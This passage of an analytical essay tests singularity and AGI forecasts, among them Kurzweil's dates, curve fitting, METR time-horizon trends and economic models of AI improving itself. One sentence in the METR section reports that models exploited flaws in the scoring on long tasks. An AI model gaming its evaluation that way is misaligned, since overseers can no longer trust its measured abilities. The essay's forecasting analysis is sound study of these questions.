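| 16 months | Kurzweil's 2024 book | 13 years | 2079 |
| 1.7 years | Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | 17 years | 2094 |
| 2.07 years | Epoch AI, machine-learning GPUs, 2006–2021 | 21 years | 2108 |
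| 3.7 years | AI Impacts, to 2017 | 37 years | 2173 |

To reach 10^26 by 2045, hardware would have to double about every six months from now on. Kurzweil's double exponential allowed for some shortening of the doubling time, but on Science Friday in 2024 he described his chart as "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means a constant doubling time. His own figure for the doubling time rose from about twelve months in 2001 to sixteen in 2024, so the trend has not steepened even on his data. The 2005 derivation of 2045 fails on its hardware premise, because even at the most favourable rate in the table, hardware would reach 10^26 more than thirty years late.

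### How the 2045 forecast changed while the date stayed put

Kurzweil writes in the 2024 book that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity," but he has changed the calculation behind the schedule. According to *Will our children become cyborgs?*, he now puts the brain at 10^14 cps instead of 10^16. The lower figure almost exactly offsets the hundredfold shortfall in hardware. By that figure, $1,000 did buy about one brain's worth of computing between 2023 and 2025. The bottom of his range in 2005 was already 10^14, so the new figure isn't arbitrary. But he adopted it after the prices were known, so the agreement is weak evidence for his forecast.

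Kurzweil also lowers the threshold in the 2024 book, which requires only the millionfold gain from merging with AI. In the sample on Penguin's site, he applies the multiple to "computational power", which at least makes it measurable. He repeated the figure at MIT in October 2025, according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025).

If a brain performs 10^14 calculations per second (cps), a millionfold gain gives each person 10^20 cps. For ten billion people, the total is 10^30 cps, compared with 10^35 in the 2005 version. The predicted year is the same in both versions, but the newer one assumes about 100,000 times less computing power.

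This target is much easier to take seriously. If price-performance doubles every sixteen months, $1,000 will buy about 20,000 brains' worth of computing in 2045, and a millionfold extension will cost about $50,000 per person. At Epoch AI's rate, it will cost about $430,000. Some people could afford the hardware at either price. It is a separate question whether anyone could connect that much computing to a brain, and what good it would do.

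### The argument for 2029

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil expects hardware equal to a brain to be available for $1,000 by around 2020, and the software to take about a decade longer. He therefore expects computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.

Kurzweil based his decade for software on progress in brain science. As AI Impacts reconstructs the argument, brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, databases of brain scans and models were doubling in size about once a year, and working models of brain regions followed soon after the data. Engineers would therefore understand the brain well enough to copy its methods at about the time that cheap hardware could run the copy.

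Kurzweil could measure the growth in scanning and data, but he assumed that understanding grows with it. A laboratory could double the sharpness of its scans every year and still not know what the scanned circuits compute. He also gives no calculation for his estimate of the ten-year lag. AI Impacts observes that he never measures the pace of software in years or compares it with the pace of hardware. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, was among those who disputed that understanding of the brain was advancing as fast as Kurzweil assumed.

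With measured prices, Kurzweil's original argument gives a much later date for human-level AI than 2029. At Epoch AI's rate, $1,000 will buy 10^16 operations per second in about 2036 or 2037, and adding the decade for software moves the date to the mid-2040s. With the revised brain estimate of 10^14, the hardware was ready by about 2025 and the software would follow in the mid-2030s, which is still later than 2029.

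### When the date looks good and the route was wrong

Kurzweil, however, has not changed his date. According to TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he said on the Moonshots podcast in January 2026, "I still predict 2029", and added that people would not be convinced in 2026 but might be in 2027 or 2028. Itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reports that he still held to 2029 in September. With AI now proving famous theorems and doing a growing share of AI research, that date looks far more plausible than it did to most experts when he first published it in 1999.

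But engineers built today's systems without copying a scanned brain or mapping the cortex. These systems are neural networks that start with random connection strengths and adjust them over enormous numbers of examples. The design borrows loosely from biology, so brain science deserves some credit. Kurzweil gives the same account in his 2024 book, where he writes that networks with many layers were a known idea for decades and took off in the mid-2010s, once computing power and training examples became cheap enough.

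In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people might train massively parallel neural nets to read documents, and he expected computers to read with understanding by the 2010s. A fair scorer would credit him with listing the right approach, though he ranked it below copying the brain, which he called "the most compelling scenario".

His more recent account leaves out the brain. In a talk transcribed on *Ray Kurzweil*, a page of updates about him, he says that in 1999 he used his data on computing prices to predict human-level intelligence by 2029. This broadens the premise to the claim that once computing is cheap enough, somebody will find a way to make it intelligent. The history of neural networks supports that claim, but the claim is too loose to yield a year because it specifies neither the price required nor how long the search will take. In 2001 he expected supercomputers to match a brain by 2010,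 so the hardware alone would have allowed any date from 2010 on.

Kurzweil's 2029 argument is about how much computing $1,000 buys, but AI companies do not train their models on $1,000 machines. By Epoch AI's figures, spending on AI chips was about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, up from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023. Companies bought more chips when they wanted more computing than falling prices would give them. This spending produced a good part of the progress that was supposed to come from cheaper hardware and brain science.

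If AGI arrives by 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for judging the overall pace. By his account, most of the experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 thought it would take a hundred years. He will not deserve credit for his premises about brain science or the price of hardware, which events have already contradicted. AGI by 2029 would also lend less support to his 2045 date than to his judgment of the pace so far, because a spending boom can make up for slow hardware progress for a few years but would have trouble doing so for another twenty.

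## Testing the shape of the growth curve

Kurzweil's predicted dates depend on a curve keeping its shape for decades. Past data rarely show whether it will, because growth that is about to level off can look almost exactly like growth that will continue. This has misled sceptics as well as enthusiasts.

### Three curves that start alike

Exponential growth has the formula x(t) = A·e^(rt), where A is the starting value and r is the growth rate. The rate never changes, so the doubling time is always 0.69/r.

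Logistic growth, the S-curve, has a ceiling K. Its formula is x(t) = K / (1 + (K/A − 1)·e^(−rt)). The growth rate is r(1 − x/K), which is close to r at the start and falls toward zero as x nears K.

Hyperbolic growth follows x(t) = C / (T − t)^k, where T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The relative growth rate is k/(T − t), so it rises without limit as t approaches T. If k is 1, each doubling takes half the time left before T.

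In the table, all three curves start at 1. The exponential and the S-curve both have r = 0.5 a year, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 100. The hyperbola has k = 10 and reaches infinity in year 22.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 55 | 36 | 92 |
| 12 | 403 | 80 | 2,656 |

At year 4 the highest and lowest values differ by about 7%, and measures of technical progress are rarely that accurate. At year 12 they differ by a factor of 33. Even someone who knew the true curve was an S-curve would have trouble estimating its ceiling from early data. Raising the ceiling from 100 to 1,000 changes the year-4 value only from 6.9 to 7.3, but it changes the year-12 value from 80 to 288.

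On a plot of growth rate against level, an exponential gives a flat line, an S-curve slopes down and a hyperbola slopes up. In the example, the S-curve's growth rate falls only from 0.495 to 0.465 by year 4, a drop that measurement error could easily hide. By year 8 the rate is down to 0.32, although x still grows by more each year than it did the year before.

### A population formula that reached infinity in November 2026

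In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a hyperbolic formula for world population in the journal *Science*. Biologists usually expected crowding to slow a population's growth, as it does with fruit flies in a bottle. The three engineers argued that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might overcome hazards better and grow faster. They fitted their formula to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of about 7%:

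N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula reaches infinity at 2026.87, which von Foerster and his colleagues gave as Friday, 13 November 2026. They estimated that the date could be off by about 5.5 years either way, so naming the day was a joke. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that von Foerster did not believe the literal prediction. He and his colleagues wanted to stir up the debate about population control. In 1962 they published a follow-up whose title, as Umpleby lists it, contrasts "projections" with "forecasts".

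| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

The formula's predictions stayed close to the actual population for a surprisingly long time. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday, the population was still slightly above the prediction. The predicted and actual curves visibly diverged around 2000, according to *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the formula.

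The formula's failure showed in the growth rate much earlier than in the total population. The formula requires growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, 2.1% in 1980, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and fell to about 1% by 2020. From roughly the mid-1970s, the population grew more slowly than the formula required, but it started above the formula's figure and took almost twenty years to fall below it. Anyone who compared only the totals in 1990 would have thought the formula was working.

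In the essay *1960*, Alexander (2019) attributes the failure to a broken feedback loop. More people had meant more inventions, which supported still more people. When population growth slowed from the 1960s, technical progress could no longer speed up in that way. Alexander thinks AI might restart the loop by turning money directly into researchers.

The date was also less certain than the 5.5-year margin suggests, because that margin assumes the formula is right. *End of the world in 2026?* suggests trying a doomsday around 2100 with k = 1.17, which also fits reasonably well. This change moves the date at which the curve reaches infinity by more than seventy years but hardly alters the curve through the past.

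### Modis, Kurzweil and the 28 milestones

Theodore Modis published a list of historical milestones in 2002, and Kurzweil's 2005 book used it as evidence that change is accelerating toward a singularity. Modis, working from the same milestones, thinks change is at its fastest now and will slow down.

The latest version of the argument is *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024). Modis took the most important events from thirteen sources and grouped them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang through the invention of agriculture to about 1990. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the length of the quiet period after it. He then assumed that all 28 were equally important, so a milestone followed by a ten-year quiet period added ten times as much complexity as one followed by a hundred-year quiet period.

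This calculation uses only the dates, so the result depends on which events the sources chose. People who write lists of great events may remember more of the recent ones. To test whether mixing cosmic and human events affected the fit, Modis dropped the two earliest milestones, and the fitted curves barely changed. This test doesn't address a possible bias toward recent events.

Modis fitted an exponential and an S-curve to the results. The two curves fit the data about equally well, except that the exponential overshot the latest point. The exponential put the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, whereas the S-curve put them in 2033, 2078, 2146, 2270 and 2515.

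Modis's "exponential" curve is a hyperbola in calendar time. Modis plots complexity against the milestone's number, 1 to 28, instead of the year. Complexity roughly doubles with each milestone, so each gap between milestones is about half the previous one, and the gaps add up to a finite total. Infinitely many more milestones would have had to happen by about 2021 or 2022, so the curve's singularity is already in the past.

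Modis reports that none of the five milestones due by 2021 occurred, which is evidence against the curve he attributes to Kurzweil's side. It would be stronger evidence if he had set a rule in advance for what qualifies as a milestone. He accepts that smaller milestones have been common, but sees none on the scale of nuclear energy, DNA or the internet. Someone else might count the neural networks of the 2010s, or AI's proofs of famous theorems in 2026, which came seven years before the S-curve's next predicted milestone.

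Modis's own forecast has weak support too. His S-curve reaches its midpoint almost exactly at the last milestone, so any evidence of a slowdown would have to come from later data. He acknowledges that the coming decline in complexity is "a direct consequence" of describing the data with an S-curve. An S-curve he fitted earlier to internet use gave a ceiling of about 72%, but use has since passed that level.

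Kurzweil expects a new S-curve to take over from each old one, so a slowdown in any one technology would not refute him. Fisher and Severini treat this dispute about the long-run path of technology as a disagreement about history, which technical expertise can't settle.

In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2025), Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto fitted hyperbolas to two lists of milestones and got singularities in 2029 and 2027. The lists cover much the same events, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. On the first list, each gap between milestones is about half of the time left before 2029. A hyperbola fitted to a list like that always gives a singularity soon after the last entry, whenever the list is compiled. The shrinking phases that Henry Adams described in 1909 were due to end in 1921 for much the same reason.

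In Bellina and colleagues' model, new things arise from combinations of existing ones, so the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. If the model moves forward in steps, the total is enormous but finite at every date. It becomes infinite only in the continuous-time version, which differs most from the stepwise one near the supposed singularity. Bellina and colleagues therefore warn against using the fitted values for long-term prediction. They also looked at US patents, a more direct count of inventions, and found faster-than-exponential growth until about 1860 and exponential growth afterwards.

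### Nordhaus's economic tests

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, defined a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he asked what economic statistics should look like if one were near, rather than relying on lists of milestones.

Nordhaus's model depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily firms can replace one input with another. If the elasticity is above 1 as computers and software keep getting cheaper, firms shift so much work to them that their share of the economy rises and growth accelerates. If it is below 1, the work that only people can do becomes the bottleneck, and growth slows. In one simulation, Nordhaus set the elasticity at 1.25 and let the productivity of information capital rise by 10% a year. Growth became extremely fast after about 70 years, even though the rate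 of innovation never changed.

| What Nordhaus measured | Sign of an approaching singularity | Result for the US |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | Above 1 | Ambiguous, close to 1 |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Failed: it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income | Rising | Passed |
| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Failed |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | Passed |
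| Productivity outside information technology | Rising, if statistics miss the benefits of computers | Failed |

Two of the six tests were positive, and Nordhaus considered both weak. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, which discusses the first version of the paper, counts the other four as rejected. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth takes off when capital's share of income reaches 80%. He estimated that the share would reach that level in about 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach the same share. *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, which also covers the 2021 version, reaches the same conclusion that there will be no singularity before 2100.

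The failed tests are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way by about 2015, when most of the data end. The evidence for the date of 2100 is much weaker. Nordhaus reached that date by extending a straight line, adding just under half a percentage point to capital's share every year. In his own model the process accelerates, so a straight line will give a date that is too late.

His tests also react slowly, because AI could speed up research inside a few companies for some time before national productivity figures showed it. If rerun today, the tests would probably detect an economic singularity well after an intelligence explosion had begun.

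### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the measure that most recent forecasts extrapolate. It gives AI models software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. For each model, METR then fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the horizon at a success rate p:

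horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the horizon at 50% success, and β describes how sharply success falls off. At 80% success, the bracket equals 1/4, so if β is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% has a 3-hour horizon at 80%.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that time horizons doubled about every 196 days over the long run. For models since 2024, it found a doubling time of 89 days, or 109 with the older set of tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts METR's "post-2023" doubling time at about 129 days as of October 2026, with a range of 104 to 158. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

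So progress has sped up compared with the years before 2024. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also cites a METR estimate that AI progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as its historical rate. Hyperbolic growth requires the doubling time to keep shrinking, and it is less clear that this is happening. A single drop in the doubling time from about 200 days to about 130 would explain most of these numbers, and the recent figure varies by more than a month depending on the start date and tasks chosen.

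METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the data much better than a hyperbola, but that comparison stops in March 2025. METR also rejects an S-curve because growth shows no sign of slowing, but an S-curve would show no clear sign of slowing at this stage either, as the table of three curves shows. METR's better argument is that fitting an S-curve to its early part gives very different ceilings.

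The measure is now least reliable at the top of its range, where it matters most. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate because the models had exploited flaws in the scoring. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the abilities useful for AI research had also become harder to measure.

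Some of these errors affect the estimated time horizons much more than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a different benchmark and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's recent figures. However, it estimates a horizon of 38 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with METR's 12.

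A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress, however. Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range in about 2023 and 2024, which may explain part of the speed-up in those years but can't explain fast growth since then.

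It is also uncertain how well the horizons carry over to ordinary work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends but very different horizons in areas outside software, such as self-driving and computer use. METR also says its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated horizons with figures for AI performance inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. However, the extrapolated horizons come from an index of other benchmarks, not from METR's direct measurements, so the conversion may explain some of the gap. Even if the true factor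 is much smaller than 33, a horizon measured on clean tasks is weak evidence of how much of a job an AI can take over.

### Holding back data and comparing dates

A simple way to test a growth curve is to refit it without the most recent data and see how well it predicts them. A forecast published before the data arrive is a better test, because nobody can adjust it afterwards. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes such a forecast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a plausible range of 15 to 40 hours. At the time, the best model's horizon was about five hours. Within weeks METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after that model, at about 12 hours.

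Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too low. The long-run doubling time of 196 days would have given about 6.5 hours for the new model, so the measured 12 hours looks like a clear acceleration. But the measurement had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the five hours is treated as exact, that interval implies a doubling time between 20 days and two and a half years, so one new point at the top of the scale can't show which curve is right.

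The forecaster should then fit rival curves and report all the resulting dates. If the milestone is a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year, at 50% success, reaching it from 12 hours in February 2026 takes about 7.4 doublings.

| Assumed curve | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 89 days | November 2027 |
| Doubling every 129 days | September 2028 |
| Doubling every 196 days | January 2030 |
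| 129 days at first, each doubling 10% quicker than the last | January 2028, then infinity in August 2029 |
| 129 days at first, each doubling 10% slower than the last | September 2029 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours | Never |

Where the table gives dates, they span a little over two years. If the starting figure is too high by a factor of 2.3, the date based on a 129-day doubling time becomes about five months later. If it is too high by a factor of 33, the date becomes 21 months later. A forecaster who reports only September 2028, or a sceptic who reports only the S-curve, hides this uncertainty. The table also doesn't show whether a 2,000-hour horizon on METR's tasks would amount to AGI.

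Von Foerster and his colleagues passed a test of this kind. They calculated that Charlemagne, using only the population data he could have had, would have predicted their doomsday, the date when their formula makes the population infinite, to within 300 years. Elizabeth I would have been within 110 years and Napoleon within 30. The predicted date seemed to settle as data accumulated. They noted that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last data point in years, but over those years the formula took the population from under three billion to infinity. Their back-test could only check periods in which larger populations kept growing faster, and that pattern stopped soon after they published.

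## Testing whether AI can speed up its own improvement

A fitted curve describes growth without explaining it, so a forecaster who expects progress to accelerate also needs to explain why it would. The usual explanation is that AI will do the research that produces better AI. Whether this would set off an intelligence explosion depends on how fast AI gets better at research compared with how fast the remaining research gets harder.

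### Where Good's and Chalmers's arguments can fail

Good's 1965 argument has three steps: people build an ultraintelligent machine, it designs a better one, and an intelligence explosion "unquestionably" follows. The first step is a forecast. The second is nearly true by definition, although it fails if no better machine is possible or if the first machine lacks the chips to test its ideas. The third is the weakest because, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an explosion need not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the design work runs short of something other than intelligence.

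The philosopher David Chalmers set out the steps more carefully in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine with human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far above that person as that person is above a mouse.

| Premise | Main support | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| There will be AI | Evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers should be able to | Brains may do something machines can't, or the engineering may stall |
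| If there is AI, there will be AI+ | Engineers can extend the method that produced the AI | The method may stop working near the human level |
| If there is AI+, there will be AI++ | Each machine can design a better successor | The gains may shrink from one generation to the next |

Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to every premise to exclude wars, bans and a loss of interest in building such machines, so a government that halted AI research would not refute him. The third premise also needs what he calls a proportionality thesis, that a machine's ability to design intelligent machines rises in proportion to its own intelligence.

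Even if the thesis is true, the loop does not have to accelerate. Suppose each machine is 10% more intelligent than its predecessor and takes five years to build. After fifty generations, the machines are 117 times as intelligent as the first, but this has taken 250 years and the rate of improvement has stayed at 10% every five years. Chalmers's conclusion could therefore be right even if an intelligence explosion never happens.

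### When the loop accelerates

Forecasters usually settle this with a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In its application to AI, A is software efficiency, which doubles when engineers can reach the same performance with half the computing power. E is research effort:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's work. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

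growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

To keep this rate constant, E^λ must rise in proportion to A^β. If effort doubles, A can rise by a factor of 2^(λ/β) before growth falls below its original rate. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Substituting A for E gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, and growth speeds up as the software improves. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth slows down.

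Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and the rate of progress is proportional to research effort (λ = 1). Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At r = 2 this factor is about 0.71, so the second doubling takes about 8.5 months. At r = 0.5 the factor is 2, so the second doubling takes 24 months.

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
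| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 34 months |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 48 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 31 years |

At r = 2, the doubling times never total more than 41 months, however many doublings there are, so growth is hyperbolic and some physical limit must stop it before then. At r = 1.2, the maximum total is more than nine years. The assumed starting doubling time of 12 months is fairly realistic. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months.

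The value of r determines whether the loop accelerates, but λ also affects how quickly, so a reader needs both to work out a date. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, assumes r is about 1.25 and λ is 0.4. Each doubling would then take 95% as long as the last, compared with 87% if λ were 1.

### Published estimates of r

In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r from the history of five kinds of software. The figure for chess is a single estimate, and the others are 90% ranges. The last column uses the formula above with λ = 1.

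| Software | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (the Stockfish program) | 0.83 | 1.16 |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.16 to 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 0.46 to 3.67 | 2.26 to 0.60 |
| SAT solvers (logic problems) | 1.28 to 6.90 | 0.86 to 0.55 |
| Linear programming (planning problems) | 0.25 to 3.10 | 8.5 to 0.63 |

Only the range for SAT solvers is entirely above 1. The estimate for chess, which has the best data, is below 1, but Erdil and his colleagues could not correct for reverse causation, such as progress attracting more effort. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this evidence inconclusive and recommends preparing for hyperbolic growth anyway.

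More recent estimates of r are higher. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill calculated central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, and Chan, Winter and colleagues cite these values in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). If r stayed in that range after AI took over all the research, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, provided nothing else slowed it down. Chan's team includes staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it describes the evidence as preliminary and the uncertainty as substantial.

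All these estimates come from periods when companies were hiring researchers and buying computers at the same time. If the computers caused part of the progress, the returns to research labour alone are lower than estimated.

Critics of the intelligence explosion often cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found research productivity falling almost everywhere in the American economy. Keeping Moore's law going, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues also conclude from the paper that steady progress in traditional industries needs ever more research effort.

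But falling productivity doesn't imply that r is below 1. Over those four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times while research effort doubled a little over four times, so r for chips was roughly 5. Ideas did get harder to find, since β was above zero, but each doubling of effort still produced several doublings of performance. Progress didn't explode because better chips did not increase the number of people designing them. Bloom's results are good evidence against forecasts that ignore diminishing returns, but they are weak evidence about what happens once the researchers are themselves software.

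### Chips, training runs and work that only people can do

The calculation with r assumes that more researchers can always do more research. But AI researchers also need chips to run experiments, and better software does not produce more chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI developers can substitute research labour for computing power. In their main model the two were strong substitutes, so the loop could accelerate on existing hardware. In a second model, which accounted for experiments growing with the largest AI systems, the two were strong complements, so even a million extra AI researchers would achieve little without a matching increase in chips.

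The two models differ on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Chan and colleagues consider this unresolved. Researchers already extrapolate some results from very small AI models to large ones, but a technique that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

In a middle case, labour and computing power matter equally, and research effort is the square root of their product. With chips fixed, doubling the AI workforce then raises effort by only 41%, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ/2 − β). The loop accelerates only if r is above 2, and all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are below that. This comparison is rough because better software also reduces the computing power a given experiment needs, which would bring the threshold back down.

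Training also takes time. Chan and colleagues note that a single run can last three months or more, which limits how often a company can turn better ideas into a better model. The company can partly get around this limit by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training. Chan and colleagues also expect internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. This shortage matters less for mathematics, programming and much of AI research, where a model can learn from its own attempts because a computer can check them.

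Some tasks may also remain beyond AI for a while. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes gains in efficiency, which let a company run more AI labour on the same chips, from gains in capability, which shrink the share of research that only people can do. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old pace, research can go at most ten times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly. Past a certain point, therefore, running more copies of the same AI barely speeds up research.

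### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) tries to combine most of these pieces. In the first stage, AI learns to do all of a company's coding. The model estimates when this will happen by extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizons, then adjusting for slower growth in computing power and staff, AI's contribution to its own development, and the possibility that longer horizons get easier to reach.

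In the second stage, AI catches up with the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. An AI that matches the top human researcher in taste is called a Superhuman AI Researcher, and the company no longer needs human researchers. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

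All three stages use the same calculation. Research effort is taste multiplied by the number of experiments the company can run. Jones's equation then gives the resulting increase in software efficiency. Efficiency multiplied by training compute (the computing power used to train a model) gives "effective compute", which determines the next AI's coding ability and taste.

Better coding helps less and less, because the company soon has more experiments ready than chips to run them on, but better research taste can keep helping because it gets more out of each experiment. In the fastest simulations, taste improves fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of research, even without better coding or more chips. This is the condition that r must exceed 1, applied to taste alone.

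The simulations range from a takeoff lasting months to one that stalls until more computing power arrives. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would come within a year of fully automated coding, and a 60% chance within three years. He had adjusted these figures upward from the model's 26% and 43%. The project acknowledges that many inputs are intuitive guesses, and Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model's takeoff speeds less than its dates.

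The model has since failed one test by underestimating how much AI speeds up progress. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's November 2026 findings that AI was making overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, that speed-up had a chance of less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They responded by moving their forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027. However, their mistake concerned the period before full automation, and nobody has data yet on the third stage.

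### Complexity brakes and ceilings

In 2011 Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that a "complexity brake" would delay the singularity. The more closely scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves expected this to slow the study of human cognition, and AI along with it.

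Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain could not be as complicated as they supposed. He argued that much of it must consist of repeated patterns, because the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes and only roughly half of those concern the brain. He also denied that software lags behind hardware, citing a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000.

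The genome argument is weak, because a short recipe can produce something that nobody understands. Modern neural networks, for example, come from fairly short programs, and researchers still struggle to explain how they work. The algorithm example is better evidence of fast progress, but it leaves out how much research the progress took, which is needed to calculate r. Linear programming, the method behind such planning problems, has one of the widest ranges in the table above.

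Engineers built today's AI without first understanding cognition, so the brake did not work as Allen and Greaves expected. Their more general point, that research gets harder, appears as β in Jones's equation. Almost everyone accepts this, but they disagree about how much harder it gets.

Walsh makes a stronger claim about diminishing returns. If each generation of AI improves by half as much as the one before, its intelligence never exceeds double the starting level, because 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on never exceeds 2. This is possible, but it is much more pessimistic than the growth model. In that model, software at r = 0.5 gains the same amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last, but growth never stops. Walsh offers the halving as an illustration and gives no data to show that AI research behaves that way.

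He also argues that intelligence may have a ceiling, because physical laws limit any machine and no computer can solve some mathematical problems. He accepts that there is no reason to think humans are near the ceiling, but sees little reason to think it is far above us. A ceiling would limit how far an intelligence explosion could go, but would not prevent it from starting. The argument therefore weakens Kurzweil's prediction of a millionfold gain more than it weakens a forecast that AI will outperform every human scientist.

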